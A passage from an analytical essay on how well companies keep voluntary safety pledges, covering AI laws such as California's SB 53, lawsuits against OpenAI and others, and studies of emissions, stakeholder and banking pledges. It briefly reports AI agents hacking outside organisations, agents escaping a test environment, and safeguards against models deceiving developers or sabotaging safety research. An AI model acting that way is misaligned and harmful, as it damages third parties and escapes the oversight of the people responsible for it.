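SB 53 also makes breaches easier to discover. Companies must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. They may not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether they follow their frameworks. The law protects employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation, but only if their job involves managing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer who discovers a danger while doing other work would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Large developers must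 also give the covered employees an anonymous way to report internally.

### New York and the European Union

The legislature's version of New York's RAISE Act would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that weakened it and brought it close to SB 53, though it still requires companies to report incidents faster than SB 53 does.

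The European Union has the strongest sanctions. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and a code of practice explains how they can comply. Signing the code is voluntary, but Meta, which refused to sign, must still show in some other way that it meets the act's requirements.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
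|---|---|---|---|
| **When does it apply?** | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| **Who decides what the framework promises?** | The company, on topics the law lists | The company, on similar topics | The company, within minimum standards |
| **How soon must companies report serious incidents?** | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
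| **Who enforces it?** | The attorney general | The attorney general, alongside a new state office | The European Commission, through its AI Office |
| **What is the largest fine?** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A fine of 3% of annual revenue would be about $2 billion for a company with Anthropic's recent revenue, or 2,000 times California's maximum for one violation. The European Commission can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. Unlike a fixed fine, both sanctions cost a company more as it grows.

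The EU's AI Office has begun to use its authority. It sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked outside organisations, according to a report cited in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act applies to those incidents.

### The complaints against OpenAI

An early test of SB 53 came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework. OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and rated it a "high" risk for cybersecurity. The Midas Project said the framework required special safeguards for such models, in case they deceived their developers or sabotaged safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have used them (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s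 new AI safety law*).

OpenAI replied that it had complied. It said it needed those safeguards only if a model with high cyber risk could also work independently for long periods, and that it had concluded from tests and the judgment of internal experts that this one could not. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

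The Midas Project answered that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for working autonomously. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, thought the wording was clear and that OpenAI had not followed it.

OpenAI may have described its original intention accurately, but it could have amended the framework before releasing the model instead of explaining its interpretation in a safety report published alongside it. Schelling warned about convenient reinterpretations of this kind. SB 53 offers no quick way to settle the dispute, because no independent body rules on what a framework means until the attorney general sues. His office told Nolan that it would not confirm or deny any investigation.

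OpenAI had demanded documents from both complainants, the Midas Project and Encode, during its legal dispute with Musk. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports that the company said it was looking for conflicts of interest or links to competitors. Critics saw the demands as pressure on groups that campaigned for regulation.

In September the Midas Project made a second complaint, about OpenAI's Astra models. It alleged that OpenAI had promised to publish risk assessments, including one on loss of control, and had not done so (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). This complaint should be easier to judge, because it depends more on whether a document exists than on what a clause means.

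In August, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of a different matter, the Hugging Face attack. At the end of September he served OpenAI with a subpoena, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued the company on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards.

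Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the state's investigations, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026). *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (Scripps News, 2026) adds that the suit accuses the company of making deceptive claims about safety. No court has yet ruled on these allegations. Deception and public nuisance are much older legal grounds than SB 53, and neither depends on how a company worded its framework.

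Other states have sued too. Florida sued OpenAI in June under its law against deceptive and unfair trade practices, and in September asked a judge to stop the company from developing new models without outside oversight. Bot Mutiny cites a Reuters report that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after Florida's request and said it would not resume without further safeguards. The lawsuit may have influenced the decision to pause, but OpenAI's agents had also escaped from a test environment again that month.

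### Does enforcement make companies promise less?

A law that holds a company to its own safety plan gives the company a reason to promise less. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, described SB 53 as requiring companies to adopt "a voluntary safety plan of your choice", be honest about it and not violate it. A company can lower its legal risk by choosing vague thresholds or leaving out promises it might struggle to keep.

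Anthropic's behaviour offers some support for this worry. In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, it published a separate compliance framework for the California law and described its Responsible Scaling Policy, which covered its wider ambitions, as voluntary. Two months later it dropped its promise to pause. SB 53 is unlikely to be the main reason, despite the suspicious timing, because Anthropic had already tried to keep the promise out of its legal framework. The company's stated reasons don't depend on the law either.

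OpenAI has moved the other way. It opposed California's 2024 bill, but in August 2026 it asked the state to strengthen SB 53. A company may accept stricter rules if they also bind its competitors, just as the battery firm in the two-firm model waits as long as its rival does. OpenAI also had reason to repair its reputation after the Hugging Face attack, so its request does not show that it would have done more on its own.

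Lawmakers can limit the problem by setting minimum standards for what a company must promise. The EU code requires companies to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that their model has not yet reached, so a company cannot comply with a general promise to be careful or with only thresholds it has already passed. But a regulator may choose the wrong standards or be slow to update them as the technology changes.

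The evidence so far suggests that enforcement affects how companies word and label their promises, but it does not show that companies have become less careful as a result. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and companies rewrote their frameworks during that time for many other reasons.

### The White House Accord of 2026

The federal government returned to voluntary promises after the incidents of 2026. On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (his administration's new name for AI). The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed the 2023 commitments, did not sign the accord.

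*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of protection. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, including whether they hack into other systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an external auditor should check it again. An independent committee of the board should oversee everyone involved and make sure the company fixes any problems.

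The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

- **By 31 December 2026**, each company will form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- **By 31 January 2027**, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim" to have held a meeting of the board committee to review its compliance.

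These promises are more specific than those of 2023, and outsiders should be able to tell whether a company has hired an auditor by the end of the year. It will be harder to tell whether the audits help. Responsible Care's outside audits had no measurable effect on emissions or accidents. Each company hires its own auditor, much as Boeing chose its own compliance consultant, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The minimum standards are also internal, so a company could meet the January deadline with weak ones.

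The accord has no legal force. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. Until then, the government cannot fine a company just for missing a deadline.

The administration still has some influence over the companies. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against businesses that deceive consumers, helps lead the task force. If a company told customers that an independent auditor had approved its controls when none had, the FTC could pursue it for deception without enforcing the accord itself. In October the FTC demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to an Axios report cited by Bot Mutiny. The companies also depend on the government for contracts and export decisions. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic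 showed that officials may use this dependence to weaken a company's limits as well as to enforce them.

Joint promises can also expose companies to antitrust lawsuits. In September customers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down AI development and so made subscriptions less valuable. The Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs do not object to companies asking the government for regulation. A law requiring every company to slow down would avoid most of the legal risk that a private agreement might carry.

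### Could Washington override the states?

Federal law can override, or pre-empt, state law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also asked for a proposal for a national law that would replace many of them. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so the administration needs a court ruling or an act of Congress.

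Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that Congress had still not regulated AI by 12 November 2026. The Democrats had just won back control of Congress and were stressing the need for regulation, which makes a simple ban on state laws less likely. A compromise could still replace SB 53 and the RAISE Act with a national standard. The effect on the frameworks would depend largely on whether the new law required companies to follow them and who could take violators to court.

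### The lawsuit to stop frontier AI

On 12 November 2026 four nonprofit groups, including the consumer organisation Public Citizen, filed a lawsuit in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. They asked the court to stop the companies from developing or deploying new frontier models. Their case rests on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, so they do not need to show that any company broke a promise.

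According to Bot Mutiny, the groups list five practices that they consider unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves repeatedly
- trying to build AGI or superintelligence
- releasing advanced models that could cause a catastrophe
- releasing models that break into other people's computers
- releasing models that their developers may be unable to contain

Private plaintiffs can use this law only if they have lost money or property. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers of AI. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, but the companies can dispute whether that ruling applies here.

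The hacking allegations are the strongest, because computer intrusion is already illegal and several companies have admitted such incidents. The claim that building more capable AI is itself unlawful is weaker, because no statute forbids it. Even a judge who found that the companies had broken the law might order better safeguards instead of halting the industry. The companies did not immediately comment, and Bot Mutiny had found no ruling by 13 November.

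Much of the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) uses the companies' own warnings against them. It quotes Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI will go "really, really badly", and Sam Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world. If such statements help plaintiffs win, executives may stop making them, and the public would know less about the risks. But securities law requires companies to tell investors about serious risks. The complaint also quotes a passage from Anthropic's prospectus about harm so large that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover it.

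## How often corporate pledges are kept

The promises examined so far, from DuPont's to Anthropic's, are well known because something dramatic happened to them, so they are a poor guide to how often companies keep their word. Suppose that of 1,000 companies that make a pledge, 600 keep it, 380 drop it without anyone noticing, and 20 break it during a public crisis. Someone who studies only those 20 will miss 95% of the broken pledges.

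Famous cases can also mislead people about causes. If none of the 20 companies had an outside enforcer, but neither did 580 of the 600 companies that kept their pledge, the comparison offers very little evidence that the lack of an enforcer caused the failures.

Larger samples reduce both problems by including every company that made a given pledge, whatever happened afterwards. Their main weakness is that researchers can usually count only what companies choose to disclose.

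### Emissions targets for 2020

Many companies promised to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by 2020 and reported their progress to CDP, a nonprofit that collects environmental data. Shirley Lu of Harvard Business School and two colleagues tracked the outcomes of these targets at 1,041 firms and published the results in *Nature Climate Change* in 2025. The counts below come from Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) or are calculated by subtraction.

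| Outcome | Firms | Share |
|---|---|---|
| **Met the target** | 633 | 60.8% |
| **Reported missing it** | 88 | 8.5% |
| **Target disappeared** | 320 | 30.7% |

A target "disappeared" if the company stopped reporting on it or moved it to a later date. Finnair did both. In 2017 the airline announced that it would cut its carbon emissions intensity by about 17% from the 2013 level by 2020. In 2020 its financial statements did not mention the target, but the airline had two new targets, for 2025 and 2045.

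Among the firms that reported a result, 88% had met their target. The researchers could check 117 of the vanished targets, which were for absolute emissions, and found that 63% of those firms would have missed. If the same proportion held for all 320 vanished targets, about 290 companies missed their targets in total, and 72% met them. This estimate is rough, because the other vanished targets may have been easier or harder to reach.

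Even 72% may overstate what the promises achieved. The companies set their own targets, which Richard Heede of the Climate Accountability Institute calls "often modest", and some would have met them without a pledge. The pandemic also cut travel and production in the year the targets were due.

Trellis' *The consequences of missing emissions targets?* reports that the 88 firms that missed their targets saw, on average, no change in their share price, press coverage, number of shareholder resolutions or ratings for environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance. Yet setting a target had earned companies favourable coverage and better ESG ratings.

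One reason for the lack of consequences is that few people knew about the failures. None of the 88 companies announced its failure in a press release. Lu's team examined 78 of their sustainability reports and found that 26 acknowledged the failure, 16 of them in plain words such as "failed" or "missed". Searches of two business news databases found coverage of the missed targets at only three companies, FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear, all of which had openly admitted missing them. After the articles appeared, shares in FedEx and Kraft Heinz fell relative to the market, and both companies later received shareholder proposals about the environment.

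Three companies are too few to prove that honesty caused the punishment. But companies were rewarded when they made their promises, and could avoid most of the penalty for breaking them by saying nothing. Lu adds that silence also hides useful information, such as whether a company missed its target because it lacked support from regulators. Stefan Reichelstein, an accounting professor at Stanford, expects targets to become more credible where companies have to pay for the carbon they emit. The penalty would then no longer depend on whether journalists read sustainability reports.

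### The Business Roundtable's statement

The emissions targets at least contained a number and a date. In August 2019 the chief executives of 181 large American companies signed a much vaguer promise, the Business Roundtable's *Statement on the Purpose of a Corporation*. The Roundtable, a lobbying group for chief executives, had said in 1997 that a company exists mainly to make money for its owners. The new statement expressed "a fundamental commitment" to all stakeholders, meaning customers, employees, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders.

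The promise was too general for anyone to check whether the companies had kept it, so Bebchuk and Tallarita (2022) looked for signs that they had meant to change. In *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?*, they reasoned that companies with a new purpose would revise their governance documents, and they reviewed those of more than 130 signatories.

- **Governance guidelines:** Many companies updated these by the end of 2020, but they generally added nothing that improved stakeholders' position, and most kept wording that put shareholders first.
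- **Bylaws:** These continued to centre on shareholders.
- **Replies to shareholders:** Investors filed more than 40 proposals about putting the statement into practice. No company accepted that it had to treat stakeholders differently as a result of signing.
- **Proxy statements:** Most companies did not mention the statement in these documents, which they send to shareholders before annual meetings.
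- **Directors' pay:** This still depended heavily on the share price.

The two scholars had criticised the statement before they did this research. In *‘Stakeholder’ Capitalism Seems Mostly for Show* (2020), they reported asking the signatories' companies who had approved the decision to sign. Of the 48 companies that replied, 47 said their board had not approved it. Chief executives would not normally change a company's purpose without asking the board, so most of them probably did not think that signing changed it.

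Defenders can fairly answer that a company may treat its workers better without rewriting its bylaws, which a review of documents cannot detect. They can also answer that a company may already have treated its workers well and had nothing to change, but other researchers have tested this. *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?* (Raghunandan and Rajgopal, 2023) found no evidence that signatories had behaved in the way the statement described. *An assessment of the business roundtable's corporation purpose redefinition* found very limited gains for stakeholders in the years after 2019, while executives' pay rose significantly.

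Glambosky, Jory and Ngo (2023) reached a more favourable verdict in *Stock market response to the statement on the purpose of a corporation*. They studied how investors reacted to the announcement and called their results "a vindication of stakeholder theory". Share prices can show whether investors expected the statement to be good for business, but not whether employees or suppliers later benefited from it.

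The evidence therefore suggests that signing the statement changed little. It is hard to call this a broken promise, though, because the companies had not committed to anything specific enough to break.

### Banks under political pressure

Most companies with emissions targets for 2020 could miss them without anyone noticing, but members of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance had powerful opponents who wanted them to abandon their promise. The alliance began in 2021 with United Nations backing. According to the Washington Examiner's *International climate banking alliance calls it quits after defections*, members had to put their operations and the activities they financed on a path to net-zero emissions by 2050 or sooner. They also had to align their financing with limiting global warming to 1.5°C. AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025) reports that the alliance had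 nearly 150 members at its peak.

Large American banks began leaving the alliance in December 2024, a month after Donald Trump won the presidential election, and Canadian banks followed. In April 2025 the alliance dropped its requirement that all members align with the 1.5°C target, but more banks left. In August its leaders paused its work and proposed replacing membership with voluntary guidance. The members approved the change, and the alliance closed on 3 October.

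A sister group for investment companies suspended its work in January 2025, soon after BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, left. The group survived by dropping its main demand in October, when it stopped asking members to commit to net zero by 2050, according to Bloomberg's *Net Zero Group for Asset Managers Walks Back Membership Goals* (2025).

Singapore Law Watch (2025) reports that the departing banks feared antitrust lawsuits. Some American politicians had alleged that banks in the alliance were illegally acting together against the fossil fuel industry. Critics saw the departures as a retreat before a president who wanted more oil and gas.

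The banks' decisions about their own targets help to separate these explanations. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, so a bank worried only about lawsuits could leave the alliance and keep its target. The Sierra Club's *US Banks Quit Climate Alliances and Targets* found that five of the six biggest American banks had left but kept their targets. The sixth, Wells Fargo, also dropped its own 2030 and 2050 goals, which fear of an antitrust lawsuit does not explain.

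The timing favours the critics, but not decisively. In October 2022, nineteen state attorneys general began investigating the six banks' membership, and the banks stayed for another two years. But the election also changed who would run federal antitrust enforcement, so legal and political pressure partly overlapped, and the legal risk may have increased.

The alliance had no good way to keep banks from leaving, because the worst penalty a voluntary club can impose is expulsion. A nuclear operator that left INPO would have risked its insurance, whereas a bank that left the alliance escaped a political problem. Relaxing the alliance's rules to keep its members made membership less demanding but did not reduce the political risk of belonging.

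Its collapse did not start a general retreat from climate targets. Net Zero Tracker's *Net Zero Stocktake 2025* (2025) found that the number of net-zero targets grew that year and few organisations had abandoned theirs. Singapore's three main banks also kept their plans. But most of these targets are decades away, and the 2020 results suggest that many disappear only when they fall due. The Sierra Club considers the American banks' remaining targets too weak to meet global climate goals.

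### Companies owned by foundations

All these pledges left companies free to abandon them. Some founders have tried to bind their companies more tightly by giving a controlling stake to a nonprofit foundation. The gift is irrevocable, and the foundation's charter usually requires it to keep the company going. Novo Nordisk, Carlsberg, Bosch and Rolex all have such owners. Foundation ownership is most common in Denmark, where there are enough of these companies for researchers to study statistically.

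In *Industrial foundations as long-term owners*, Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018) treat foundation ownership as a commitment device in Schelling's sense. They followed 394 foundation-owned Danish companies from 2003 to 2012 and compared them with about 50,000 others.

| | Foundation-owned | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| **Chance of surviving beyond 40 years** | 30% | 10% |
| **Share of companies alive at 30 that are gone by 60** | 30% | 80% |
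| **Average share of assets funded by owners' capital** | 52% | 42% |

The comparison in the first row is biased in favour of foundation-owned companies. A founder typically hands over a company when it is already mature, perhaps 30 years old, so companies that failed young never had the chance to become foundation-owned. The second row compares only companies that had reached 30, and the gap remains wide.

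Size could also explain some of the difference, since the foundation-owned companies had 817 employees on average and the others 38. Foundation-owned companies were still less likely than other large companies to close or be taken over in any given year, but the difference between them and family businesses was too small to be statistically significant. Much of the apparent benefit may therefore come from having a patient owner with a controlling stake, whether or not that owner is a foundation.

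Founders also choose which companies to give to a foundation. A founder who has built a cautious, durable business may be more likely to do this, in which case the company was durable before the foundation owned it. Thomsen and colleagues acknowledge this, and warn that forcing companies to adopt foundation ownership would probably cause problems.

### Survival and fidelity to a mission

The Danish figures show that foundations are good at preserving a company when their charters require it. They do not show whether a foundation would accept lower profits, or the company's closure, to protect the public, because a company can last a century without serving any social purpose.

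*The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise* (Eldar and Ørberg, 2026) distinguishes nonprofits that own a company for its income, which they spend on charity, from those that own one to control how it behaves, as OpenAI's nonprofit originally did. The nonprofits that own Novo Nordisk and Carlsberg belong to the first group. The Carlsberg Foundation's charter supports science and the arts, and the closest it comes to a rule about responsible business is a duty to brew beer to a high standard.

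A foundation that depends on a company's income may push the company harder for profit. In 2025 Novo Nordisk's foundation, normally a passive owner, reportedly hastened the chief executive's departure because it feared the company was falling behind competitors and would not earn enough. According to the two scholars, the foundation was protecting the money it gives away.

Some research suggests that foundation owners improve conduct. In *Foundation Ownership and Sustainability* (2025), David Schröder and Steen Thomsen compared listed foundation-owned companies around the world with others of similar size in the same industry. The foundation-owned companies had better environmental and social scores. They also kept up this work during the 2008 financial crisis, when other companies cut back, as Copenhagen Business School's *Research* reports. This result is the most relevant here because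 a crisis tests whether companies maintain good conduct when money is short.

Eldar and Ørberg point out in *Response* that the main sample contained only 69 foundation-owned companies, and that these may just have been better run. The foundation-owned companies' average ESG score was about 57, against 47 for the comparison group and more than 75 for the world's leaders. ESG scores are also a crude measure of what a company does for society. An earlier draft of the study found foundation-owned companies better than family businesses and no worse than investor-owned ones, so the result depends somewhat on the method. Several business-owning foundations, including Carlsberg's, helped pay for this research.

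Outside investors seem to weaken the effect. Schröder and Thomsen (2025), in *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance*, found that foundation-owned companies were at least as profitable as their peers, but that unlisted ones invested and earned more than listed ones. They suggest that outside shareholders' demands for short-term earnings may reduce the benefit of a committed owner. Eldar and Ørberg likewise expect the hardest test to come when a company pursues a broad social goal with outside investors' money. OpenAI and Anthropic both fit that description, unlike almost all of the Danish companies.

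### Promises where one breach is too many

None of these studies measured whether companies keep safety promises that could lead to catastrophe if broken. They looked at tonnes of carbon, wording in bylaws, years of survival and ratings. The scoring of AI companies' White House commitments counted published evidence. The research on Responsible Care came closer because it counted fatal accidents, but nearly all of them were far smaller than Bhopal.

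An average success rate means less when a single failure can be disastrous. If one company misses its emissions target by 1,000 tonnes and another beats its own by the same amount, their combined emissions are still on target. But if one laboratory loses control of a dangerous AI system, the harm is not offset by nine others keeping theirs contained.

Rare disasters are also hard to find in a sample. Suppose one in every 1,000 breaches of a certain safety promise leads to catastrophe. A study with 88 breaches, as many as Lu's team had, would have only an 8% chance of including a catastrophe. Most such studies would record many broken promises and no catastrophe, and managers could easily take this as evidence that the promise had been unnecessary. NASA's managers made a similar mistake each time a shuttle came back safely with damaged O-rings.

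Emissions targets also have a known deadline, whereas a promise to pause takes effect only if a danger appears. A company that has never reached its threshold for pausing has not broken its promise, but that does not show whether it would pause if it reached the threshold.
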